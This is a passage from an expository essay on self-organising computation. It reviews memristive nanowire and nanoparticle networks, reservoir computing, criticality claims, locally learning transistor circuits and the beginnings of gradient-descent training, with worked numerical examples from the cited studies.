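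They do suggest how one might recognise it. A network would have to routinely solve problems that none of its agents could solve alone, across a wide range of mental tasks. An observer could also look for stable groups of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. A convincing test would have to give the single agent the same tools and as much computing time as the group, since otherwise the advantage might come from extra resources and not from interaction. It would also have to account for people in the network. Tomašev and colleagues would still count a network that hires humans for narrow or physical tasks, in a weaker sense, provided the agents set the goals and coordinate the work.

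Part of the case for a patchwork was that single agents had uneven skills and could not sustain long tasks. Tomašev and colleagues cited a limit of under three hours for most models on software work, measured by how long the same task takes a person. In 2026, however, Astral Codex Ten put the limit for the best models at close to a full day. If single agents keep improving at this rate, one may become generally intelligent before any network does, through training that people designed.

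## Networks that assemble themselves from nanowires and nanoparticles

Thompson's search configured a chip whose grid of cells Xilinx had already laid out. Nanotechnology researchers make circuits whose layout nobody draws. They scatter tiny wires or particles over a surface fitted with electrodes and pass current through whatever network forms. The contacts between the parts are memristive junctions, whose resistance depends on past current or voltage, so the network changes with use.

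Stieg, Avizienis and colleagues (2012), in *Emergent criticality in complex turing B-type atomic switch networks*, named an early network of this kind after Turing's B-type machine. An outside agent had to set Turing's switches one by one, whereas a single voltage across one of these networks can change many junctions. Caravelli, Milano and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Organising Memristive Networks as Physical Learning Systems*, argue that such devices could let sensors and robots learn on the spot using little energy.

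### How the networks form

Zhu, Lilak and colleagues (*Online dynamical learning and sequence memory with neuromorphic nanowire networks*, 2023) made a nanowire network by growing selenium wires and putting them in a silver nitrate solution, which turned them into silver selenide. They then placed drops of the mixture over a grid of 16 electrodes, where the wires settled in a random tangle. Other teams use silver wires coated with a polymer called PVP, which blocks electrons but lets silver ions through. Hochstetter, Zhu and colleagues (*Avalanches and edge-of-chaos learning in neuromorphic nanowire networks*, 2021) tested a network half a millimetre square with roughly 25,000 wires, or about one per 10 square micrometres. The polymer coating was just over a nanometre thick.

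Nanoparticle networks usually form in a vacuum. *Long-range temporal correlations in scale-free neuromorphic networks* describes how experimenters place a surface with ready-made electrodes in a beam of metal particles, which land at random and join into groups separated by tiny gaps. A connected path between the electrodes first appears at a certain coverage, called the percolation threshold. Bare metal particles conduct wherever they touch, so a much denser layer would behave like a sheet of metal. Experimenters therefore stop the beam close to the threshold, where the gaps still control the current. Nanowires don't need such precise timing, because their coating insulates them even where they cross.

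### One junction

Where two coated silver wires cross, a voltage pulls silver ions out of one wire and through the coating towards the other. There the ions turn back into metal and build up a filament. Conductance rises steeply as the filament closes the gap, because electrons can tunnel across a narrow enough gap. When the voltage stops, the filament dissolves, mainly because a thin thread of metal has a large surface for its volume, and shrinking that surface lowers the system's energy. According to Caravelli and colleagues, this short-term memory lasts from milliseconds to seconds.

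In tin nanoparticles, the electric field instead moves surface atoms into small mounds that narrow the gap between particles. A strong or lasting field can make a mound bridge the gap. The mounds sink back when the voltage stops, and current can break a complete bridge by pushing its atoms out of place. These changes typically take microseconds.

Two general equations describe both kinds of junction:

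dx/dt = F(x, u)

y = H(x, u) u

Here u is the input, such as a voltage, and y is the output, such as the resulting current. The internal state x records how past inputs have changed the junction, for example how far a filament has grown. The first equation gives how fast x changes, and the second is Ohm's law with a conductance H that can change.

Hochstetter and colleagues used a simple version of F to simulate silver nanowires. For a voltage V of constant sign, the rule is:

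- above 0.01 volts, x grows at a rate of V − 0.01
- between 0.005 and 0.01 volts, x stays the same
- below 0.005 volts, x shrinks at a rate of 10 × (0.005 − V) until it reaches zero

The filament bridges the gap when x reaches 0.010 volt-seconds, and x cannot exceed 0.015. Suppose a junction starts with no filament and receives 0.02 volts for 1.5 seconds, after which the voltage drops to zero. x grows by 0.01 per second during the pulse and shrinks by 0.05 per second afterwards. The resistances in the table are calculated with the simulation's formula for tunnelling.

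| Time (seconds) | Voltage | State x | Resistance (kilohms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | on | 0 | 12,900 |
| 0.5 | on | 0.005 | 12,900 |
| 0.9 | on | 0.009 | about 4,600 |
| 0.95 | on | 0.0095 | about 350 |
| 1.0 | on | 0.010 | 12.9 |
| 1.5 | on, then off | 0.015 | 12.9 |
| 1.6 | off | 0.010 | 12.9 |
| 1.7 | off | 0.005 | 12,900 |
| 1.8 | off | 0 | 12,900 |

For most of the first second, the growing filament has little effect on the current. The resistance then falls a thousandfold within about a tenth of a second. The junction keeps conducting for 0.1 seconds after the voltage stops, and by 0.3 seconds no trace of the pulse remains. A second pulse that arrived before then would complete the filament sooner because part of it would still be in place.

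### How one junction affects the others

Each junction responds only to its own voltage and state. But its voltage depends on the rest of the circuit, because the voltages along any path between the electrodes must add up to the applied voltage.

If two junctions in series share 0.022 volts, the one with the higher resistance might take 0.014 volts and leave 0.008 for the other. Only the first is above the threshold of 0.01 volts, so only its filament grows. As the first junction becomes more conductive, its voltage falls towards 0.01 and the second's rises towards 0.012, crossing the threshold, so the second filament starts to grow too. If the total were 0.018 volts, the second junction would get no more than 0.008, and only the first filament would grow.

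The same thing happened on a larger scale when Hochstetter and colleagues simulated 100 wires with 261 junctions. The shortest route between the electrodes crossed nine junctions, so the network needed 9 × 0.01 = 0.09 volts to form a conducting path. At 1.1 times that voltage, a junction next to an electrode became conductive after about 0.8 seconds and passed voltage on to its neighbours. The path grew inwards from both electrodes and was complete after about 6 seconds. Above the threshold, the network's conductance rises about a thousandfold. An avalanche is a run of switching events in which each helps to trigger the next.

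The conducting path is a clear case of self-organisation because nobody selects the junctions that form it, although a person sets its endpoints by choosing the electrodes.

Changes of this kind alter the conductance of existing junctions, which Caravelli and colleagues call reweighting. A large current can also cause rewiring by heating a wire until it breaks, after which a filament may grow across the break. The new filament behaves much like any other, but rewiring permanently changes the circuit's layout, whereas training an ordinary neural network leaves its hardware unchanged. *Tomography of memory engrams in self-organizing nanowire connectomes* reports that short-term changes in conductivity can also become lasting traces spread across a network.

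### Training only the readout

The most common way to use these devices is *reservoir computing*. An experimenter feeds a signal into the network, called the reservoir, and records voltages or currents at several electrodes. A computer then learns to combine the recordings into the desired answer, usually as a weighted sum. Nobody trains the junctions, although they keep changing in response to the signal.

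This can work because the network transforms its inputs in ways that a weighted sum cannot. For example, no weighted sum of two inputs a and b, each 0 or 1, gives 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. But if an electrode happens to give a signal proportional to the product ab, the readout can compute a + b − 2ab, which does. The network also retains traces of recent inputs, so the readout can use those as well as the current ones.

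Many physical systems have these properties. The survey *Beyond Silicon* (Fischer, Ay and colleagues, 2026) lists soft robotic bodies and a bucket of water among the reservoirs that researchers have used. Success at reservoir computing is therefore weak evidence that a material resembles a brain. Fischer and colleagues also point out that a reservoir may have to be much larger than a fully trained system of the same accuracy, because training does not adapt the reservoir to the task.

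Zhu and colleagues tested their silver selenide network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They converted each image's 784 pixels into one-millisecond voltage pulses, with higher voltages for brighter pixels. They sent the pulses one after another into a single electrode and recorded the voltage at up to five others. They trained a digital classifier on the recordings from 50,000 images and tested it on 10,000 new ones. With five electrodes recorded, the classifier had 39,200 weights to learn, one for each combination of digit, time step and electrode (10 × 784 × 5).

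| Electrodes recorded | Weights updated after each image | Weights trained by gradient descent in batches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6% | 86.6% |
| 5 | 93.4% | 91.4% |

Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, gets about 92 per cent of MNIST digits right when a computer runs it directly on the pixels. The nanowire device therefore did about as well as having no reservoir at all, or slightly better. Small neural networks with trained internal layers passed 99 per cent in the 1990s. The choice of training method made a difference of 5 percentage points with one electrode, while adding four more electrodes improved the better method by only 1.8 points.

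Zhu and colleagues take the improvement with more electrodes as a sign that the network transforms its input nonlinearly. This is reasonable, since a linear classifier gains nothing from extra linear copies of a signal except help in averaging out noise. But both of their classifiers used the device's recordings. To measure what the nanowires contributed, an experimenter would have to train the same classifier, by the same method, on the raw pixels.

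Their second experiment tested memory, which suits the device better. They repeatedly sent the device the sequence 1, 4, 7, 5, 1, 4, 7, 9, using different handwriting each time. The computer had to reconstruct the image of an earlier digit from signals recorded while later digits passed through. It learned from 7,000 examples, and they scored its reconstructions on 500 others by structural similarity to the original images. On average, the reconstructions improved as the computer used signals from more of the later digits, up to four, and then levelled off.

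Some of this success came from the regular order of the digits. Both 5 and 9 are followed by 1, 4, 7, so it is impossible to tell from the next three digits which of the two came before. The fourth digit differs, and the reconstruction of 9 improved sharply when it was included. A system could exploit this order without remembering any particular image. To test for memory, Zhu and colleagues replaced the network's conductance signals, which carry traces of the past, with voltage signals, which carry almost none. The reconstructions became worse, which suggests that the network did retain something of the earlier digits. An ordinary computer could store the images and return them exactly, so the result is interesting as a property of the material, not for its performance.

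More connections do not necessarily make a better reservoir, which is further evidence against the critical-mass idea. In *Dynamic Reservoir Computing with Physical Neuromorphic Networks*, Xu, Gottwald and Kuncic (2025) simulated networks of 500 wires and used them to forecast the Lorenz system, a set of three equations with chaotic solutions. They measured success in Lyapunov times, the time in which a small error grows by a factor of about 2.7. Their best forecasts lasted 4.9 Lyapunov times with 2,119 junctions and 6.3 with 9,905, but only 0.7 with 123,671. In the densest network, the voltage spread so evenly that only about 15 per cent of the junctions received enough to change, and all the outputs looked alike.

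### Feedback to the network itself

In *associative learning*, the experimenter applies feedback to the network so that the junctions themselves store the association between an input and an output. Loeffler, Diaz-Alvarez and colleagues did this in *Neuromorphic learning, working memory, and metaplasticity in nanowire networks* (2023), using a silver nanowire network with nine input and nine output electrodes. They presented simple patterns on a 3 × 3 grid, such as a plus sign or a cross, by switching on the corresponding inputs, and each pattern had its own target output.

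During training, the apparatus compared the current at each output with a threshold, then adjusted the voltages at the output electrodes to bring the current at the target output closer to the threshold and move the others away from it. After passing other patterns through the network, the experimenters presented the first one again to see whether the currents still indicated the right output. They modelled this test on the n-back task, in which a person watches a series of items and says whether each one matches the one n steps earlier.

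In some runs the experimenters added reinforcement. If the network failed a test, they raised the target's threshold for the next round and lowered the others, so that training drove more current along the correct path.

| Task | Without reinforcement | With reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Two 2 × 2 patterns, 2 steps back | 23 of 50 rounds fully correct | 44 of 50 |
| Two 3 × 3 patterns, 2 steps back | 48% | 71% |
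| Two 3 × 3 patterns, 6 steps back | 41% | 100% |
| Several 3 × 3 patterns, 1 step back | 61% | high |
| Several 3 × 3 patterns, 7 steps back | 37% | high |

With two 3 × 3 patterns and no reinforcement, the network did no better than guessing. On the last task, a random guess would be right about 14 per cent of the time, so the network's 37 per cent accuracy after seven steps shows that the junctions kept some trace of the earlier pattern. Loeffler and colleagues compare this with the old rule that people can hold seven items in mind, plus or minus two. The similarity does not mean much, because accuracy was only 37 per cent and the experiment stopped at seven steps. A digital memory can store seven such patterns perfectly in 63 bits.

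Reinforcement improved performance. In simulations, it strengthened the paths to the target output and weakened the others, which turned a fading trace into a lasting one. Nothing in the network identified the target output, so the experimenters had to supply that information through the thresholds they set.

A third approach controls the network with constant voltages, without a trained readout or repeated feedback. Mensing, van der Wiel and Heuer (2026), in *Nanoparticle Networks for Neuromorphic Computing*, simulated up to 225 metal particles linked by organic molecules and surrounded by eight electrodes. One electrode received the input, another gave the output, and the voltages on the other six changed how the network transformed the signal. As in Thompson's experiment, the device can do many things, and a user would have to search for voltages that gave the desired function. Those voltages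 would then stay fixed.

### Avalanches and the comparison with brains

Researchers often call these networks brain-like because they show signs of *criticality*, the state of a system at the border between two regimes, where a small disturbance can set off changes of any size. Many neuroscientists suspect that brains process information best near criticality, and groups of neurons grown in the laboratory show avalanches of activity of many sizes.

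Hochstetter and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real nanowire network. They held the voltage just above the level at which a conducting path forms and recorded sudden changes in conductance. They divided the recording into short intervals and counted a series of consecutive intervals with activity as one avalanche. Its size S was the number of events and its duration T the number of intervals. Near a critical point, both should follow power laws:

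P(S) ∝ S^(−τ) and P(T) ∝ T^(−α)

Power laws alone are weak evidence of a critical point, because random processes without one can produce them too. A stricter test is whether the average size of avalanches that last a time T grows as T raised to the power (α − 1)/(τ − 1). The measured exponents were τ ≈ 2.05 and α ≈ 2.25, which predict a power of about 1.2. The power measured directly from the average sizes was also 1.2, so the network passed the test.

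However, these exponents differ from those of neurons. According to Hochstetter and colleagues, experiments on cultured neurons agree with τ = 1.5 and α = 2, which predict a power of 2. An avalanche that lasts twice as long is therefore four times as large on average in neurons, but only about 2.3 times as large in nanowires. Some researchers report that avalanches in nanoparticle networks match those in brain tissue quantitatively, although a model of such networks gives exponents close to the nanowire values. Even identical exponents would not show that two systems compute in the same way. Magnets also produce avalanches of many sizes as their magnetisation changes, although they do not perform tasks such as recognising digits.

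A person may also have to bring the network to the critical point. In the nanowire simulations, avalanches stayed small below the threshold voltage, and some were unusually large well above it. With nanoparticles, the experimenter tunes the density instead, and filaments that break and re-form can then keep the network near criticality. *Self-organized Criticality in Neuromorphic Nanowire Networks With Tunable and Local Dynamics* (Michieletti, Pilati and colleagues, 2025) reports critical behaviour in separate regions of a nanowire network and that electrical stimulation can adjust this behaviour.

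Evidence that criticality is useful comes mostly from a different kind of critical point, the edge of chaos, which is the border between ordered and chaotic behaviour. In an ordered network, a small disturbance dies away, while in a chaotic one it grows until the network's state becomes unpredictable. Hochstetter and colleagues simulated networks on both sides of the edge and used them to turn a triangular wave into other shapes. When the target was a wave of twice the frequency, accuracy (where 1 is perfect) rose from zero in strongly ordered networks to 0.79 near the edge. For a square wave, accuracy peaked at 0.86, just on the ordered side, and dropped to about 0.6 in chaotic networks. For a sine wave, which is already close to a triangular one, ordered networks scored 0.98 or better, so the edge gave no advantage.

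The avalanche statistics that prompted the comparison with brains appeared under a steady voltage. The wave tasks used an alternating voltage, and near the edge of chaos the avalanche sizes no longer followed power laws. The experiments therefore do not show that brain-like avalanches make a network better at any task. The simulated readout also used the voltage of every wire, whereas a real device can be read at only a few electrodes.

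Xu, Gottwald and Kuncic (2026), in *Intrinsic neuro-synaptic spiking dynamics and resonance in memristive networks*, found that voltages inside a simulated network rise and fall like nerve impulses as a conducting path forms. The similarity is limited, because a neuron recovers after each impulse and can fire again within milliseconds, while a junction in the simulation can spike again only after the path breaks.

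### Who supplies what

In the experiments on digits and patterns, the five elements of design came from the following sources:

| Element | Source |
|---|---|
| Material | Researchers chose the metal and coating, and made the wires by chemical synthesis |
| Wiring | Chance, within the density and electrode positions that researchers set |
| Rule of adjustment | The movement of silver ions, together with a digital algorithm for the readout or the feedback |
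| Objective | Researchers, who decided which answer was correct for each input |
| Data | Researchers, who chose the images and patterns and how to turn them into voltages |

Chance determines more of the wiring in these networks than it did in Thompson's chip, and their junctions adjust without a program. This makes the networks hard to engineer. Kasdorf, Simpson-Ochoa and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Memristive Nanowire Network Models via a Unified Computational Framework*, note that experimenters cannot measure the state of single junctions and lack established methods for reproducing a network's behaviour. Caravelli and colleagues add that nobody yet knows how much energy the devices would need for real tasks, or how many associations they can store.

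Self-assembled networks still need an objective, because the physics that forms a path is unrelated to the task. Voltage builds filaments along easy routes between the electrodes, whether the signal represents a handwritten 7 or random noise. The path from a plus sign to a particular output was correct only because Loeffler and colleagues had assigned that output to the plus sign. Caravelli and colleagues hope that future networks will need less external training, which would leave more of the computation to the material. Something would still have to favour useful changes over useless ones, as natural selection did for nervous systems. So far, people have done this by specifying the correct outputs.

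## Transistor circuits that adjust themselves

The junctions in a nanowire network change in ways unrelated to its task, so experimenters have to train a separate readout or keep correcting the network from outside. *Machine Learning Without a Processor* (Dillavou, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) describes a transistor circuit that needs less outside intervention, though a person still has to supply the correct answers. Each element responds only to the voltages across it, but its changes usually reduce the error of the whole circuit.

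### Two copies of one network

The circuit is a grid of 16 nodes connected by 32 identical elements. A person sets the inputs by holding some nodes at chosen voltages and reads the output voltage at another node. The circuit calculates the output physically, as current spreads through the grid and the voltages settle within a few microseconds.

The transistor in each element works as an adjustable resistor, not as a switch. Its conductance K, which measures how easily current passes, follows

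K ∝ G − V_th − V̄

where G is the voltage on the gate, the terminal that controls the current. V_th is a fixed threshold of about 0.7 volts, and V̄ is the average of the voltages at the element's two ends. A capacitor stores the gate voltage, which has the same role as a weight in an artificial neural network. Because K also depends on V̄, the output is not simply a weighted sum of the inputs. An earlier version of the circuit used ordinary resistors and lacked this property, so it could not have learned XOR (whether two inputs differ) at any size.

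Dillavou and colleagues built the grid twice so that the circuit could compare its own answer with a better one. The *free* network receives only the inputs. The *clamped* network receives the same inputs, and a feedback circuit also holds its output closer to the correct value:

clamped output = free output + η × (correct output − free output)

The number η, between 0 and 1, sets the size of this nudge. Each transistor in the free network has a twin in the clamped network, and the two take their gate voltage from the same capacitor, so both networks always have the same settings. Each pair also has its own amplifiers, a multiplier and a switch, which charge or discharge the capacitor according to the rule

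dG/dt = (V_F² − V_C²) / (V₀R₀C₀)

Here dG/dt is the rate at which the gate voltage changes. V_F is the voltage across the element in the free network, and V_C is the voltage across its twin in the clamped network. R₀ is a 100-ohm resistor that sets the charging current, C₀ is a 22-microfarad capacitor, and V₀ is a constant of about 0.33 volts that depends on the amplifiers and the multiplier. The rule is local because an element uses no information about the rest of the grid.

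### One update

The smallest useful example has two elements in series. The first connects an input at 0.40 volts to the output, and the second connects the output to ground, at 0 volts. If they conduct equally well, the free output is 0.20 volts. Suppose the correct output is 0.30 volts and η is 0.5. The clamped output is then 0.25 volts.

| | First element | Second element |
|---|---|---|
| V_F (volts) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
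| V_C (volts) | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| V_F² − V_C² | 0.0175 | −0.0225 |
| Change in G after 100 microseconds | +2.4 millivolts | −3.1 millivolts |

For the first element, V₀R₀C₀ is 0.33 × 100 × 0.000022 = 0.000726 volt-seconds, so its gate voltage changes at 0.0175 / 0.000726, or about 24 volts per second. In the experiments, learning was on for 100 microseconds at a time, so each step changes the gate voltage by about 2.4 millivolts. The first element then conducts slightly better and the second slightly worse, and both changes raise the output. If the gate voltages started near 3 volts, the output rises by about 0.3 millivolts, so the circuit needs hundreds of such steps to get close to 0.30 volts.

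These figures use the components' nominal values. In *Understanding and embracing imperfection in physical learning networks*, Dillavou, Guzman and colleagues (2025) tested single elements with this resistor and capacitor and found that the gate voltage changed about twice as fast as the formula predicts. They think the resistor was too small for the multiplier chip.

### Why local changes reduce the error

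The rule relies on the fact that fixing the voltages at some nodes of a resistor network makes the other voltages settle at the values that dissipate the least total power. The transistor circuit does this approximately. Each element dissipates K × V², where K is its conductance and V is the voltage across it.

Clamping the output adds a constraint, so the clamped network cannot dissipate less power than the free one. In the example above, if both conductances are 1, the free network dissipates 0.20² + 0.20² = 0.080 and the clamped network 0.15² + 0.25² = 0.085. The two are equal only if the free output is already correct, so that the clamp changes nothing. Reducing the difference in power, P_C − P_F, therefore moves the output towards the correct value.

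An element can work out how to reduce this difference from the voltages across it, without a model of the entire network. Changing one conductance alters voltages everywhere, but the voltages already minimise the power, and small shifts near a minimum make almost no difference to it. Only the direct effect of the element's own conductance remains. Raising K by a small amount changes P_C − P_F by V_C² − V_F² times that amount, so the element should change K in proportion to V_F² − V_C². Because the clamp affects voltages throughout the grid, each element receives a signal about an error at a distant node.

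Stern, Hexner and colleagues (2020) introduced this method as *coupled learning* in *Supervised Learning in Physical Networks*. They simulated networks of pipes with up to 2,048 nodes, using pressure in place of voltage. One network learned to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones with 95 per cent accuracy on new images, compared with 98 per cent for logistic regression on the same data.

Coupled learning is closely related to the method that Scellier and Bengio proposed in *Equilibrium Propagation* (2016). In an electrical version of equilibrium propagation, the trainer injects a small current proportional to the error instead of fixing the output voltage. In an ideal circuit with very small nudges, this method performs exact gradient descent on the error. Coupled learning has no such guarantee, although Stern and colleagues found that it gave very similar results in simulation. The built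 circuit is further from the theory, because tiny nudges produce signals too weak for real components and Dillavou and colleagues therefore set η to 0.5 or 1. The evidence that their circuit learns comes from experiment, not from a proof.

According to the review *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026), equilibrium propagation differs from backpropagation, the usual algorithm for training neural networks, more in how it computes the gradient than in what it optimises. A local rule removes the need to calculate each change centrally, but the trainer still chooses what counts as an error.

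### What the built circuit learned

For XOR, the experimenters applied 0 or 0.45 volts to each of two input nodes and held two other nodes at constant voltages. The output was the voltage difference between two further nodes, which had to be 0 when the inputs matched and −0.087 volts when they differed. The experimenters showed the circuit the four cases in random order, and after about five seconds of learning it gave nearly the right output for all of them.

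In a second task, the circuit took about four seconds to learn to reproduce a curve through eight points, which rose in a straight line and then levelled off. These times count only the periods when learning was on. Including the time spent switching between examples, training took about twice as long.

The circuit corrected its errors in a regular order. In the curve task, it corrected the average output within 0.04 seconds, the slope by about 0.4 seconds and the bend last. With XOR, it corrected the average first, then the effect of each input separately, and finally the effect of the two together. Dillavou and colleagues found much the same order in 29 curve tasks, though the curves all had the same general shape. Artificial neural networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones.

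Once trained, the circuit used about 10 to 20 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per element to produce an answer, not counting the equipment that applied the voltages. Dillavou and colleagues estimate that an efficient supercomputer uses about 15 picojoules for each weight in a neural network, and a specialised AI chip about 1, so the prototype was no more efficient than existing digital hardware. They expect a version on a chip to settle a hundred times faster and use a hundredth of the energy.

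Learning used much more power, about 100 milliwatts per element. The whole circuit used about 32 joules in its ten-second XOR training run, enough to perform the trained task roughly 100 billion times. The capacitors are also poor long-term memories because their voltages drift, and Dillavou and colleagues expect future versions to store the settings digitally.

Their main argument for larger circuits is that all elements update at the same time, so a training step need not take longer as the circuit grows. They estimate that about ten million elements would fit on 10 square millimetres of chip. Nobody has built a circuit that large, and they do not know which pattern of connections would work best or how total training time would increase with size.

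### Imperfect components

In the later study, Dillavou, Guzman and colleagues trained the circuit on two tasks in turn. Its settings kept changing, whereas a perfect circuit would have found settings that suited both tasks and kept them. The longer the circuit trained on one task, the worse it became at the other.

The main cause was probably an error of about 5 millivolts in the output of each multiplier chip. This error makes the gate voltage drift by about 2 volts per second, even when the free and clamped voltages are identical. The drift hardly matters in the example above, where the rule changes the gate voltage by 24 volts per second. But the learning signal shrinks as the output approaches the correct value, while the drift does not. For an element with 0.20 volts across it, the drift is as large as the learning signal when V_F and V_C differ by about 4 millivolts.

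The experimenters' remedy, *overclamping*, nudges the output by a large, nearly constant amount and makes the learning time proportional to the error. The signal then stays stronger than the drift, and the circuit still takes smaller steps as it improves. They tested this by having the circuit divide eight points in a ring into two classes. With ordinary clamping, accuracy fell rapidly as they made the ring smaller, whereas the overclamped circuit classified every point correctly. However, overclamping gives a larger role to the outside controller, which has to time each step according to the size of the error.

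Overclamping also let researchers look for *double descent*, a pattern in the errors that neural networks make on new examples. As the number of weights approaches the number of training examples, this error can rise to a peak, but with still more weights it falls again. In *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent*, Dillavou, Rocks and colleagues (2025) could not easily change the size of their 32-element circuit, so they varied the number of training examples from 1 to 64. The circuit had to classify points by which side of a line they lay on, and the researchers deliberately mislabelled 7 per cent of the training examples. The circuit's error on new points peaked at five training examples, but only with overclamping.

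The measure of error penalised a wrong output more heavily the further it was from the correct side. The percentage of new points that the circuit misclassified had no such peak and rose as the examples became fewer. In the second descent, then, the mistakes became less extreme but not less common. Small digital networks with seven or eight adjustable weights gave similar curves, so on this task the 32 elements performed about as well as a quarter as many ordinary weights. One reason is that a conductance, unlike a weight, cannot be negative.

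### Larger circuits in simulation

The learning transistor circuits described so far were built in real hardware, but researchers have tested larger circuits and other kinds of learning only in simulation. In *Physical Reinforcement Learning*, Dillavou and Mishra (2025) simulated a circuit that learned from rewards instead of correct answers. Each of its four outputs estimated the value of one action. A program usually chose the action with the highest estimate, received a reward from a simulated environment, and then nudged the chosen action's output towards a score based on that reward and the rewards expected from the next state onwards.

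In an environment with four states, the circuit found the best of the 256 possible strategies in 8 of 10 trials. A circuit of 44 transistors also found an optimal route to a goal on a 3 × 3 grid in 8 of 10 trials. Ordinary software was still needed to compare the outputs, make occasional random choices and store the previous state. Dillavou and Mishra chose the objective by specifying the rewards.

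In *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits*, Pandey, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated circuits with up to 13,664 transistors, using the manufacturer's model of a real transistor. They also retrained each circuit with random differences between transistors and noise in the voltage measurements.

| Task | Transistors | Ideal components | With faults and noise | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
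| Classify radar signals into two types | 147 | 97.2% correct | 95.3% | 87.5% (logistic regression) |
| Recognise handwritten digits | 1,247 | 98.1% correct | 96.9% | about 96% (linear classifiers) |
| Generate sentences from 122 tokens | 13,664 | up to 100% grammatical | 99.8% | none given |

The circuit classified 69 of the 71 radar test signals correctly, and the baseline comes from previously published work. The digit images had only 64 pixels, compared with 784 in the MNIST images that Zhu and colleagues used with their nanowires. Even so, both circuits did somewhat better than the linear methods, which suggests that the local rule still works with over a thousand transistors.

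For the language task, the circuit received up to seven tokens, such as words and punctuation marks, and predicted the next one. It learned from 5,762 sentences about quantum mechanics, written in a restricted vocabulary and grammar. To generate a sentence, a program repeatedly chose a token according to the output voltages and added it to the input. With little randomness in these choices, every sentence was grammatical and 57 per cent were absent from the training set. With more randomness, 95 per cent were grammatical and 73 per cent were new.

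Pandey and colleagues represented each token by 16 numbers that they derived from SciBERT, a conventional neural language model already trained on scientific papers. The circuit did not have to learn from scratch which words are similar, because SciBERT had extracted that information from a far larger body of text. The experiment shows that a simulated circuit can learn to combine such representations within a small grammar, but not that it can learn a language from raw text.

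The circuits also did less collective learning than their number of transistors might suggest. In the language circuit, each of 112 inputs connects directly to each of 122 outputs, with no nodes in between. Because the inputs have fixed voltages, each output depends only on its own 112 transistors. The circuit therefore acts as 122 separate groups, which influence one another only through the program that compares their outputs. The digit circuit has no intermediate nodes either. The radar circuit has five, but training changed the gate voltages between the inputs and these nodes by an average of only 4.7 millivolts, compared with 546 millivolts for the direct connections from inputs to outputs. It is not yet known whether the rule can train large networks with many intermediate layers, like those in modern AI systems.

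Training can in effect change a circuit's wiring as well. In the digit circuit, 18 per cent of the gate voltages fell below the threshold, which switched those transistors off. Nobody selected these connections for removal, and the circuit worked well without them. *A Conservation Law for Equilibrium Propagation and Coupled Learning* (2026) describes a destructive case of the same process, in a simulated random circuit trained on examples it could not all satisfy at once. The rule appeared to remove connections until no path led from inputs to outputs.

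### One transistor as a neuron or a synapse

In Dillavou's circuit, the transistor needs a capacitor to store its setting and several chips to change it. Pazos, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *Synaptic and neural behaviours in a standard silicon transistor* that an ordinary commercial transistor can do some of this by itself if engineers operate it in an unusual way. By their count, conventional circuits need at least 18 transistors to imitate a neuron and six to imitate a synapse.

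Engineers normally ground a transistor's bulk, the silicon beneath the current's path. Pazos and colleagues left it ungrounded, or connected it to ground through a second transistor acting as an adjustable resistor. At a high enough voltage, fast electrons knock other charges loose, and positive charge builds up in the bulk. This charge lets more current through, which frees more charge, until the current suddenly jumps.

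The jump resembles a neuron firing. Input pulses add charge until the device crosses a threshold, and the charge leaks away between pulses, much as the voltage across a neuron's membrane returns to rest. The experimenters could control how quickly the charge leaked away by adjusting the second transistor. The second transistor also removed most of the differences between devices from different chips, which had been a serious problem with one transistor alone.

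Pazos and colleagues imitated a synapse using a single transistor with its bulk terminal unconnected. Positive pulses lowered its resistance and negative pulses raised it. Some changes faded within 1 to 100 milliseconds, like short-term changes in a synapse. Others lasted much longer, probably because charge became trapped in the insulating layer under the gate. The device held at least six resistance levels for 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours.

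"Imitation" here means that the transistor's electrical response resembles that of a neuron or synapse in having a threshold, a leak, or a resistance that depends on past pulses. The physical causes are different. The device has no learning rule, so the experimenters decided when to send a positive or a negative pulse. In a network, other circuits would have to control how each synapse changes, as the amplifiers and multipliers do in Dillavou's elements.

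Pazos and colleagues tested individual devices and two-transistor cells, not a network. They note that with earlier technologies, at least seven years passed between the first artificial neuron or synapse and the first working neural network in hardware. They expect faster progress with their transistors because factories already mass-produce them.

### The part that nobody designed

In the 32-element circuit, nobody chose the final gate voltages or calculated the changes that led to them. No element can compute XOR alone, and none receives the correct answer directly, so Dillavou and colleagues reasonably call the learning emergent. The order in which errors disappear may also meet part of the stricter standard that Krakauer and colleagues set for emergence. This order describes the whole circuit's behaviour briefly, without reference to the 32 gate voltages, and it held for nearly all the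 tasks tested.

People designed the elements and the grid, derived the rule, chose the tasks and prepared the examples with their correct answers. The title *Machine Learning Without a Processor* is accurate in that no processor calculated the changes to the gate voltages, but a small computer applied each example during training and switched learning on and off.

The teacher of Turing's B-type machine had to work out which switches to change. The circuit solves this problem because its teacher needs to know only the correct output, and the elements make small adjustments by themselves. Stern and colleagues derived the rule the elements follow, which relates the voltage across each element to the error at the output.

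## How far neural network training resembles self-organisation

The learning rule in Dillavou's transistor circuit approximates gradient descent, the method engineers use to train nearly all of today's software neural networks. Nobody chooses the final weights of such a network, and its abilities sometimes surprise the people who trained it. Some researchers therefore describe training as a kind of self-organisation.

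### Gradient descent

Gradient descent repeats one small change many times:

w becomes w − η∇L

Here w is the list of all the network's weights, and L is the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the ones its trainers want. The gradient, ∇L, lists how steeply L rises as each weight increases. The learning rate η is a small positive number that sets the step size. Because of the minus sign, every weight moves in the direction that lowers the loss. A program usually estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, which makes the steps slightly noisy.

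A chain of two units shows how this works. The first unit multiplies the input by w₁ and the second multiplies the result by w₂, so an input of 1 gives an output of w₁w₂. Suppose the correct output is 2 and the loss is ½(2 − w₁w₂)². The slope of the loss with respect to w₁ is then −w₂(2 − w₁w₂). If both weights start at 0.1, this slope is −0.1 × 1.99 = −0.199, and with η = 0.1 the first step raises w₁, and likewise w₂, by about 0.02. That step raises the output only from 0.010 to 0.014, but the output reaches 0.34 after 10 steps, 1.20 after 15 and 1.88 after 20.

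Before training, engineers choose four things:

- the architecture, meaning how many units there are and how they connect
- the loss
- the data
- the optimiser, meaning the exact form of the update, including the learning rate

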